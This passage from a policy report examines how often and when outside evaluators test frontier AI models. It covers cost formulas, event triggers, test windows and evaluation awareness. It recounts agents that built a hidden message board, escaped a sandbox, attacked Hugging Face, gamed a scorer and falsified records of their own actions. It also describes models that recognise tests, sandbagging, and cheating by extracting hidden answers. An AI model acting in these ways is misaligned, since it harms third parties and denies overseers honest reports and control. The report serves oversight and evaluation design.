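or about half of what it was. To achieve this with the calendar alone, the company would need a review every 47 days, nearly eight a year instead of four. The trigger has a cost too. If four such faults occur in a year, it sets off about three extra reviews, which makes seven in all. One false alarm a year would use up the saving unless the extra reviews were smaller than the regular ones. They often can be, since the evaluators already know where to look.

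The average makes the trigger look better than it is, because the missed faults are probably not a random 30%. They are likely to be the quiet ones, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which also got past a scheduled report. A review can miss things as well, and this matters more than one might expect. If each review has a chance s of noticing a fault, the average delay is

P/2 + P × (1 − s)/s.

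The second part is the time lost when evaluators miss the fault in a review. If they review quarterly and catch half of all faults, they take 135 days on average to find one. If they review every 180 days and catch 90%, they take 110 days. On these invented figures, less frequent but more careful reviews find faults sooner, which supports Anthropic's decision in 2024 to test half as often. The formula slightly underestimates the delay with the less careful reviews, because evaluators who repeat the same test tend to repeat the same mistake.

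### When another review costs more than it saves

Let K be the cost of one review, including staff time, computing and delayed work. Let r be the number of harmful changes in a year and h the expected harm from one of them for each year it goes unnoticed. If P is now the interval in years, the company pays for 1/P reviews a year, and each change goes unnoticed for P/2 on average. The total yearly cost is

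K/P + r × h × P/2.

Lengthening the interval lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, and solving for P gives the best interval:

P = √(2K/(rh)).

Suppose a review costs $500,000, four harmful changes occur each year, and each causes $4 million of expected harm per year while unnoticed. Then 2K is $1 million, rh is $16 million, and P is the square root of one sixteenth, or a quarter of a year. At that interval, the company spends $2 million a year on reviews and suffers $2 million a year of expected harm. Reviewing twice as often, or half as often, would raise the total by only 25%, from $4 million to $5 million, so the company doesn't need to find the exact best interval.

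The calculation needs a rough estimate of h, the expected harm per year, and people disagree enormously about it. An expected harm of $4 million a year could mean steady low-level fraud, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $4 billion disaster. Someone who thinks the disaster is a hundred times as likely should want reviews ten times as often, about every nine days. Nobody can carry out a full review that often, so they should probably want tighter limits on the model instead.

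The formula also shows why a company and a regulator, both acting in good faith, might choose different intervals. The company pays all of K, but much of the harm falls on other people. If the company counts only a quarter of the harm, its best interval doubles from three months to six. This is one of the better arguments for letting someone other than the company set the minimum frequency.

Cheap checks should be much more frequent than expensive ones. If an automated test costs $5,000 instead of $500,000 and covers the same faults, its best interval is also about nine days. Triggers lengthen the best interval between full reviews. If they catch 70% of changes, only the remaining 30% are left to scheduled reviews, and the interval grows from three months to about five and a half. That is slightly longer than the 5.2 months the buffer allowed, before any deduction for jumps. The company should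 use the shorter of the two, because the cost formula does not include a limit that the models must not pass.

### What control theory adds

Engineers face the same choice when they design automatic controls. A controller can measure and correct a machine at fixed times, or only when the machine has drifted too far. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) calculated how much better the second method is in a simple case.

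One comparison of periodic and event-based correction uses a random walk, a quantity that wanders unpredictably, which a controller can push back to zero. It measures error by the variance, the average squared distance from zero. Under a periodic rule with an interval g between corrections, the variance grows steadily from zero to g (in suitable units) before each correction, so it averages g/2. Under an event-based rule, the controller acts only when the quantity reaches a distance a from zero. The quantity takes a² units of time on average to get that far, so the two rules make equally many corrections if a² equals g. The average variance under the event-based rule is then a²/6, or g/6, which is a third of the variance under the periodic rule.

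The gain comes from timing, because a periodic controller sometimes corrects a quantity that is already near zero and at other times leaves uncorrected one that has drifted far away. When Åström and Bernhardsson compared the event-based rule with an ordinary periodic controller, which holds a steady correction between measurements instead of resetting the quantity at once, the ratio rose from 3 to 4.7. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements. It also proves that, for a single quantity of this kind, no other event-based rule with the same average number of samples does better.

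The threefold figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because a model's abilities mostly rise instead of wandering around zero, and a review doesn't reset them. If they rose at a constant rate, the buffer formula would give the exact date they reached the limit, and waiting for a signal would gain nothing. Event-based testing helps with what is unpredictable, such as jumps in ability, faults and new attacks.

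It also depends on observing the quantity all the time to detect when it reaches the limit, even though the controller makes few corrections. Åström and Bernhardsson allow for very frequent measurements instead, provided the gaps are short compared with the average time between corrections. If a programme expected to act about once every 90 days, a daily automated check would probably be frequent enough, but a monthly one would not.

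Developers can meet this condition for some signals, because they have the logs and can run automated tests on every new version. Outside evaluators usually can't, because they see a model only when the company gives them access, and between visits they depend on what the company publishes or chooses to tell them. If they agree to test "when something changes", they save effort only by trusting the developer to watch for changes. Without their own live feed, they are better off testing on fixed dates and using each visit to check whether the developer's triggers went off when they should have.

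## Writing the triggers for extra tests

A developer that continuously monitors its models can see many changes on the day they happen. Event-driven tests use this information, but only if the developer and its evaluators have agreed beforehand which changes trigger a test and what each side must do when such a change occurs.

### From the change to the verdict

Suppose outside evaluators examine a company's internal coding agents in March and conclude that the agents can't switch off the software that monitors them. That conclusion depends on the agents having no permission to edit the software. The company and the evaluators therefore write a trigger that requires a new test if any agent gets that permission, even for an hour.

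In May an engineer grants the permission so an agent can fix a bug. An automated check compares the day's permission changes with the trigger and finds a match. This is much safer than relying on the engineer to remember a rule somebody else wrote two months earlier.

A named member of staff then has two days to tell the evaluators what changed, when, and what the agent has done since. In the arrangement Charnock and colleagues describe, the two sides next decide whether they need a new review and how broad it should be. Here the review can be narrow. The evaluators check whether the agent altered the monitoring and whether it could have done so unnoticed. They don't test the model's knowledge of biology, because that hasn't changed.

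After the test, the evaluators renew the March conclusion, narrow it or withdraw it. They might find that it still holds for every agent except those with the new permission. The trigger should also specify what happens while they work, because otherwise it can go off without changing anything. In this case, the company could take the permission away until they finish. Stelling and colleagues want companies' safety frameworks to pair signs of risk with required safeguards in much the same way, as Anthropic's earlier if-then commitments did.

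### What can set off a test, and who sees it

Charnock and colleagues suggest running extra tests in response to large gains in capability, more computing power at the time of use, wider access to tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, failed safety controls and serious incidents. The table gives examples with illustrative thresholds, and a company would have to set its own.

| Kind of change | Example of a written trigger | Who can see it first | What to test |
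|---|---|---|---|
| **More training or inference compute** | Further training beyond a set amount, or twice as much computing per task | The developer | Dangerous abilities |
| **A jump in scores** | A result well above the forecast from earlier models | The developer; outsiders only after release | The ability concerned and those close to it |
| **New tools or permissions** | Internal agents gain access to the internet or to monitoring code | The developer; customers, for released products | What the agents can now do, and whether monitoring covers it |
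| **Weakened monitoring** | A monitor is off, or covers less agent traffic than agreed, for more than a day | The developer, and on-site evaluators who can read the logs | What the monitor missed, and whether the repair works |
| **A failed safeguard** | Somebody finds a repeatable way to get forbidden help | Often outside researchers or attackers | That safeguard and similar ones |
| **An incident** | A model acts outside its test environment | The developer or the victim | What happened, and other models under the same controls |

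Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, needs its own trigger because increasing it can make a model more dangerous without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in were using a very large amount of reasoning effort, and that some agents tried increasingly risky ways of completing their tasks as they used more. A company that tested a model with a small computing budget and then raised the budget would have little idea how the model would behave.

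A list of triggers covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so triggers drawn from those companies' frameworks would probably have the same gap. Companies could partly close it by letting any evaluator or safety staff member request a short review after seeing something they can't explain.

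### Why triggers are worth having

The main argument for triggers is that they prompt a review when the risk has changed. A quarterly review may come when little has happened and repeat the last one's findings. But if a company gives its agents new powers the day after a review, the agents could use them for almost three months before anyone outside the company looks. Charnock and colleagues add that triggers direct scarce evaluators to where they are most useful and let them fit the review to the event.

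Triggers may also affect decisions before any test takes place. If a new permission triggers a review, the engineer has a reason to ask whether the agent needs that permission. But a team that wants to avoid a review might stop looking for anything that would require one, or split one large change into several small ones. To catch split changes, triggers should count all the changes since the last full test together.

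A sensitive trigger catches more real problems but produces more false alarms. Suppose a company gets 24 alerts a year, four of them real, and a full test takes 20 staff-days. Testing after every alert would take 480 staff-days. If someone first spends a day checking each alert and passes on only the real ones, the total falls to 104. The saving depends on the person doing the first check, who may be tired, junior or under pressure to keep an experiment running.

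### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of further improvement had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a training run that uses twice as much computing power and a method twice as efficient counts as a fourfold rise. The six-month limit covered fine-tuning and other gains that don't need a large training run.

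The time limit may often have been the first of the two conditions to be met. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in training doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, computing alone would take about a year to rise fourfold, although better algorithms would shorten that time.

An auditor can check whether the company applied a fixed multiple. But staff have to estimate how much extra computing an algorithm is worth, and the total is a poor guide to any particular skill. Training on a modest amount of well-chosen biology data might matter more than a fourfold increase in everything else. Anthropic's current policy instead relies on scheduled risk reports, with an extra analysis in between if a model is significantly more capable. The word "significantly" can cover cases that a number would miss, but outsiders can't easily tell when the company should have done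 the extra analysis.

Both versions largely depend on an increase that has already happened. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, possibly before adequate safeguards exist. A rule triggered by a visible jump may therefore take effect too late. By the time the jump appears in test results, the company already has the model, its staff may be using it, and someone could steal it.

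A margin helps if growth is smooth, but a jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 could take a model from just below the trigger to well past the limit. Developers therefore also need triggers they can apply in advance, such as a plan to use much more computing power or a new training method that did unusually well in small experiments.

### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want to attach conditions to audit findings. This amounts to conditional certification, in which a finding lapses automatically when an important condition fails. The evaluator might certify that a particular version of a model, behind particular filters, refused a particular set of dangerous requests, which is a much narrower claim than "this model is safe".

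If a conclusion lapses automatically, the company has to make the case for renewing it. Otherwise, the conclusion stands until the evaluator shows that a change matters, often without being able to see the change. Automatic lapse also gives the company a reason to report changes promptly, provided it needs the certificate for something, such as a release, an insurance policy or a government contract.

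The conditions have to specify which changes are material, because developers change their systems constantly and a certificate that lapsed with every small correction would be useless. Chemical plants have formal procedures for approving changes, but frontier AI has no shared definition of a material change. California lets a company use its own definition, so a company could apply that definition and the EU Code's test to the same update and get different answers.

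It may be impossible to know how much a change matters without running the test that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. The effect also depends on the setting, since web search may add little to a homework helper but a great deal to an agent that can run code. Staff can judge each change by which earlier findings it undermines. Adding web search would undo a finding about what a model can do without outside information, but not a finding about who can veto a release. Where staff can't tell, they can quickly compare the changed version with the last fully tested one to decide whether a longer test is necessary.

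This does not cover assumptions that nobody wrote down. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its models escaped in July 2026. The validation evidently relied on a piece of shared software with flaws that nobody at the company knew about.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software through a known weakness and bring back a "flag" as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the protections that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full abilities. The company was supposed to keep the models off the internet and apart from one another.

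About ten weeks earlier, in May, agents in training had found a way to leave messages for each other. By late May, an internal team had seen both the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

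In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

Between 10 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then got into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI began stopping the tests after another alert on 19 July and connected them to the intrusion the next day.

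Several ordinary triggers would have gone off before any of this reached Hugging Face. A rule to stop the test and bring in a reviewer after unauthorised internet access would have applied about six weeks before the break-in. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. This is easier to see afterwards, and a large company's security staff deal with many false alarms. But OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. Its staff had the information but no such rule, so the decision was left to whoever was on call.

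The restart after 5 July was also a missed opportunity to test. Agents had got past the isolation, and OpenAI had then rebuilt part of it. Under conditional certification, either event would have made the earlier validation lapse, and the company would have had to test the isolation again before putting the same models back inside.

On 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since changed the default for the most severe alerts, so responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

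OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. These monitors were not running on the July tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during the investigation. A day's warning is plenty for a team that has to act within 30 minutes, but it leaves very little time to arrange an outside test. Internal staff will therefore have to respond first to a fast incident, and outside evaluators can check their response afterwards.

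### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest example so far of an outside test triggered by an incident at a frontier developer. METR had already published a list of possible questions for such an investigation. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the two organisations agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

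Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They expected to stay for two days and began with about 80 transcripts, records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI gave them about 200 more during the visit, but the full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. They therefore warned in their first report that they could not draw confident conclusions.

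OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August, and during that visit they worked out that the transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI's own check put the share at roughly 30%. For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, the company supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, it would have missed most of the evidence.

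The final report, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95% of these agents.

METR also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive, which in July had described models going to extreme lengths to obtain the solutions to their test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their method as well as their answer. Telling agents that they may stop when a task seems impossible might remove this incentive, whereas hiding the answers more carefully would not have.

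In its searches, METR found only a handful of agents that considered warning a human and none that gave a warning, so a company can't count on its models to report an incident. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Evaluators need early access to records that the models can't alter, so a trigger should require staff to preserve the logs before they repair anything.

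### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement covered only the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the first warnings in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and the planned repairs. METR could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it had no mandate to ask why staff had let the evaluation continue on 27 June, which was probably the most important question for anyone designing triggers.

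The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR reports that the company's own researchers couldn't use it either. Quarantining a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would repeat the attack or do something worse. Companies could decide in advance how evaluators would get supervised access to a quarantined model.

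METR could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not search it directly. The team had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the agents' work, expects there are others, and could not rule out that the agents had misled it. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. METR accepted no other payment.

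OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI deserves credit for repeatedly widening the team's access, though it had no obligation to grant any. But the company also set the dates and limits of the investigation.

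### Notice, scope and speed

The break-in became public because Hugging Face noticed it. Most of the changes in the table above have no outside victim to notice them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators will depend on the developer for accurate and timely notice. Some of that dependence is avoidable. Evaluators on site could receive the same automatic alerts as the security team. Those who visit occasionally could ask for a complete log of alerts, including those staff dismissed, and examine a random sample. An evaluator who had seen the 27 June alert in such a log could at least have asked why the evaluation was still running.

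Vague wording makes late notice easy to defend. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises to notify evaluators of significant incidents "as appropriate" can decide that an incident was not significant and still keep its promise. A promise to report any unauthorised internet access by a model under test within 24 hours leaves the company much less discretion.

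Each trigger should also have a default scope, since the company and the evaluator will find it hard to agree on one during a crisis. If a model escapes from a sandbox, the default could cover the model's behaviour, the controls that failed and the staff's response, starting from the first recorded warning. The company could ask to narrow the scope and the evaluator could ask to widen it, and the published report would record any disagreement. With rules on access, confidentiality and publication already in place, evaluators could start within a day or two of an incident.

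These triggers would not always require a full investigation. Gomez and colleagues recommend rapid assurance reviews, an established method in internal auditing that gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. An unscheduled review can examine a new kind of jailbreak, a fault in the monitoring or a release that went ahead without the required approvals. But they cite an average of 110 days between major model releases, so an eight-week review would take up about half that time and could describe a model already close to being replaced. METR's team published its findings on a very complicated incident four weeks after signing its agreement, which suggests that reviewers can often be faster if the company cooperates.

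Some triggers, mainly those for incidents and failed safeguards, go off only after somebody has suffered harm. Companies can reduce this problem by also writing triggers for near misses, such as an attempted escape that the sandbox stopped, or an agent that asks for credentials it doesn't need. These are more common than disasters and easier to investigate. After a serious one, Gomez and colleagues suggest reviewing the affected area more often for a while, to confirm that the repair still works after further changes. OpenAI, for example, repaired the shared service in early July, but its agents had a new message board by July 8.

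## Running a test that is rushed or expected

Whether a calendar date or a trigger starts a test, evaluators may have too few days to finish it. If the test is expected, the company and its model may also behave better than usual. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because weeks of notice help both evaluators and the company prepare.

### What evaluators do in a test window

The test window is the time between evaluators gaining access to a model and the decision their findings should inform. The AI Security Institute does as much as it can before the window opens. By then, its staff have designed and reviewed the tests and drafted the report, including the kinds of claim they expect to make.

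Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, is harder to do in advance. It can involve trying different prompts, getting round the model's refusals or building software that lets it use tools, and it can change a result a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that on one test of AI research skills, the model did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard kind. Evaluators with three days are unlikely to find an improvement like that, so they may report that a model can't do something it can.

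The institute has described three tiers of testing, and surprising or worrying findings at one tier can lead to the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some manual work take another week or two. Full expert testing, which may include trials with human participants, takes several weeks. A model that worried the evaluators at every tier could therefore need well over a month of testing, so a short window is most harmful for the most dangerous models.

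Evaluators also lose time to events they don't control. METR had two weeks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final version. On 12 November it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

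METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. But it could not run OpenAI's agent software on exactly the same tasks as its own standard setup, and it examined only 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, too few for confident conclusions about hidden intentions. It also relied on unverified written assurances from OpenAI, including one that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning.

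### How long evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the test windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026, with details that Anthropic and METR have published. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Window | Known limits |
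|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5**, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access four weeks before release | Preliminary results six days before release |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5**, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max**, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Late bug warning; one comparison incomplete |
| **Claude Opus 4.5**, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days | None disclosed |
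| **Claude Opus 4.5**, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least two or three days of adversarial testing |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | Few sabotage scenarios; no other route to harm |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; less time for testing | No formal assessment |
| **Claude Opus 4.6**, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | None disclosed |
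| **GPT-5.5**, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Biology only |

The list includes only disclosed windows, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot checks, so it can't show an industry average. The windows can still be usefully compared with 20 business days, the appropriate length under the EU Code for most systemic risks and methods. Under AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, the same minimum is often necessary for substantially new systems. METR had access to GPT-5 for about that long, while the UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6.

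Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, had the clearest reason to want more time. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial, time-consuming new experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement, which Apollo endorsed, that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

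A contemporary review, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, objected that outside testers were getting only days while the gap between releases had shrunk to a month or two. The reviewer expected that they would have been comfortable with the release if the testing had been done properly. This criticism is fair, because a company can release a safe model after a bad test, and that outcome is little evidence that the next release will be safe.

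Sometimes outside testers get no time with a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, although that model too was restricted to selected American organisations. The institute could still find faults in Mythos 5.1 after release, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone outside the company used the model.

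Rushing also affects a company's own tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with that model because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A misaligned model could then influence its own results. Ryan Greenblatt's argument that release pressure lowers the quality of safety work also applies here.

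### Fixed windows, flexible windows and unfinished tests

A fixed window lets both sides plan staff, computing and supervision around known dates. Charnock and colleagues point out that the right length is hard to choose before evaluators understand the system, and that a firm deadline discourages them from following up a surprising result. A flexible window stays open until evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing certain tests or answering each question to a stated level of confidence. Its cost is harder to predict, and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient.

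For a release, a fixed minimum testing period with an extension that depends on the findings probably works best. If automated tests show that a model is well below every threshold, testing ends after the minimum period. If they show a large jump, the evaluators get extra weeks for expert testing, up to an agreed maximum, without negotiating for them. The minimum period should restart if the company replaces the checkpoint or discovers a bug that could change the results. Under that rule, METR's testing period for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have restarted on 12 November.

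When a test is unfinished on the release date, the company should treat its result as unknown. It should delay the release if the test concerns a capability near a threshold, or if the release would make the model's weights public. If the model is a small step beyond one that evaluators have fully tested, the company could release it to a limited group while they finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an example of a limited release, in which a small group of trusted partners got the model first and general release was planned for the following weeks.

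A company might reasonably worry that this would let a slow evaluator hold up its product. The maximum length resolves most of that concern. If the evaluators had the full window, a stable model and the access they asked for, the company can go ahead when the maximum expires, as long as it says what is missing. The company shouldn't benefit from a delay it caused.

Any unfinished work needs a publication date. Anthropic promised a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, released the model on 5 February 2026 and published the report on 10 February. The delay was short and the company had announced it, but customers were using the model before outsiders could read the full argument that it was safe to use.

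Readers can often spot a rushed test from the system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. The most useful details are the dates when evaluators gained access and stopped work, because "access a week before launch" may include a weekend, setup and writing the report. The company should also state which version the evaluators tested and whether it was the final one. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the released model. Without such confirmation, the findings may apply only to a version that was never released.

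Words such as "preliminary" and "limited" also deserve attention, as do planned tests with no results. In the same system card, Anthropic says it failed to get Opus 4.6 to perform properly on a test of whether a model could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection, and had no replacement ready. If a card lists no such failures, the testing may have gone well, or the company may have left them out. It also helps to know who could change the evaluators' text. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

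### Models that recognise a test

Even with enough time, evaluators may measure how a model behaves when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute studies it. The model plays a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers also examine how well the model can distinguish tests from real use and whether it tends to do so.

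The institute reported these results for Opus 4.6 and two earlier Anthropic models:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mentions being in a test, unprompted** | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| **Picks out the test from two conversations** | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| **Recognises a single conversation as a test** | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second measure. The third is harder to interpret, since a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%. But the overall pattern is worrying, because the newest model was the best at recognising tests and the least likely to mention it. An evaluator who counted only such mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The institute found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, but cautioned that the model might behave differently given a real opportunity.

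Anthropic tried to measure how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. It gave Opus 4.6 pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction in those numbers that roughly corresponds to "this is a test". The researchers then ran automated tests of the model's behaviour while suppressing that direction as strongly as they could without making its answers strange. As a control, they suppressed directions derived from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

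Only one of the four test-related directions the researchers suppressed had a clear effect. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention being tested and moderately more likely to misbehave, mainly by helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. In separate scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, frame somebody for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction they suppressed.

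So ordinary tests may make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is. The experiment can't confirm this, because the model may recognise harmful requests partly by checking whether they might be tests. If so, suppressing that awareness would weaken a safeguard that also works with real users. The experiment also covered only one model, was run by that model's developer, and could suppress only the forms of awareness that the researchers managed to locate.

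A model could also hide a dangerous skill by failing tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic had another model search 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of this, and staff who checked the suspicious ones found no explicit case. It also compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks, since a model that began to sandbag partway through training should then score lower. Scores dropped markedly on eight tasks. Anthropic could explain six of the drops and thought the other two were probably harmless. It acknowledges that both checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words.

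METR (2026) had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about the test environment and used what it found to cheat. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and relied partly on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

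METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if the next models looked much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because evaluators don't get deep access to the company's internal systems. Giving them more time with the same access wouldn't help.

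Testing earlier checkpoints may help more. Charnock and colleagues write that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow instructions, can increase during training and then disappear from the model's visible reasoning. Mentions of being tested rose during the training of OpenAI's o3. A company that saw such mentions rise and then suddenly fall should want to know why. Charnock and colleagues also cite a test version of an Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

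### What inspections in other fields show

Companies can prepare for a test too. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies that know the date can curate documents and influence how staff behave. Nobody has measured how much this happens at AI companies. Three cases from other fields are informative, although none directly compares announced with unannounced checks.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied workplaces in dangerous industries in California. They compared 409 that the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% in the inspected group relative to the other. The researchers found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

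Inspections were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that they made the workplaces safer. It doesn't show that surprise was the reason, because the comparison group had no inspections and announced ones might have worked as well. The benefit also may not carry over fully to AI, because a factory inspector can look for a missing guard on a machine, while AI evaluators are still working out what to look for.

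*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions during inspection weeks. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals.

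The study suggests that staff work differently when they know inspectors are present, and that the improvement fades when the inspectors leave. It doesn't identify what the staff did differently. The visits were unannounced, so spot checks may have the same problem. Surprise can stop an organisation from preparing beforehand, but once inspectors arrive, they see people who know they are being inspected.

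In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

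An unannounced laboratory test would have missed this, because the software responded to the test's conditions, not its date. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so the case is not evidence of how often models do this. But it does show that surprise, which makes it harder for a company to prepare, solves a different problem from realism, which makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested.

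### Making a test harder to prepare for

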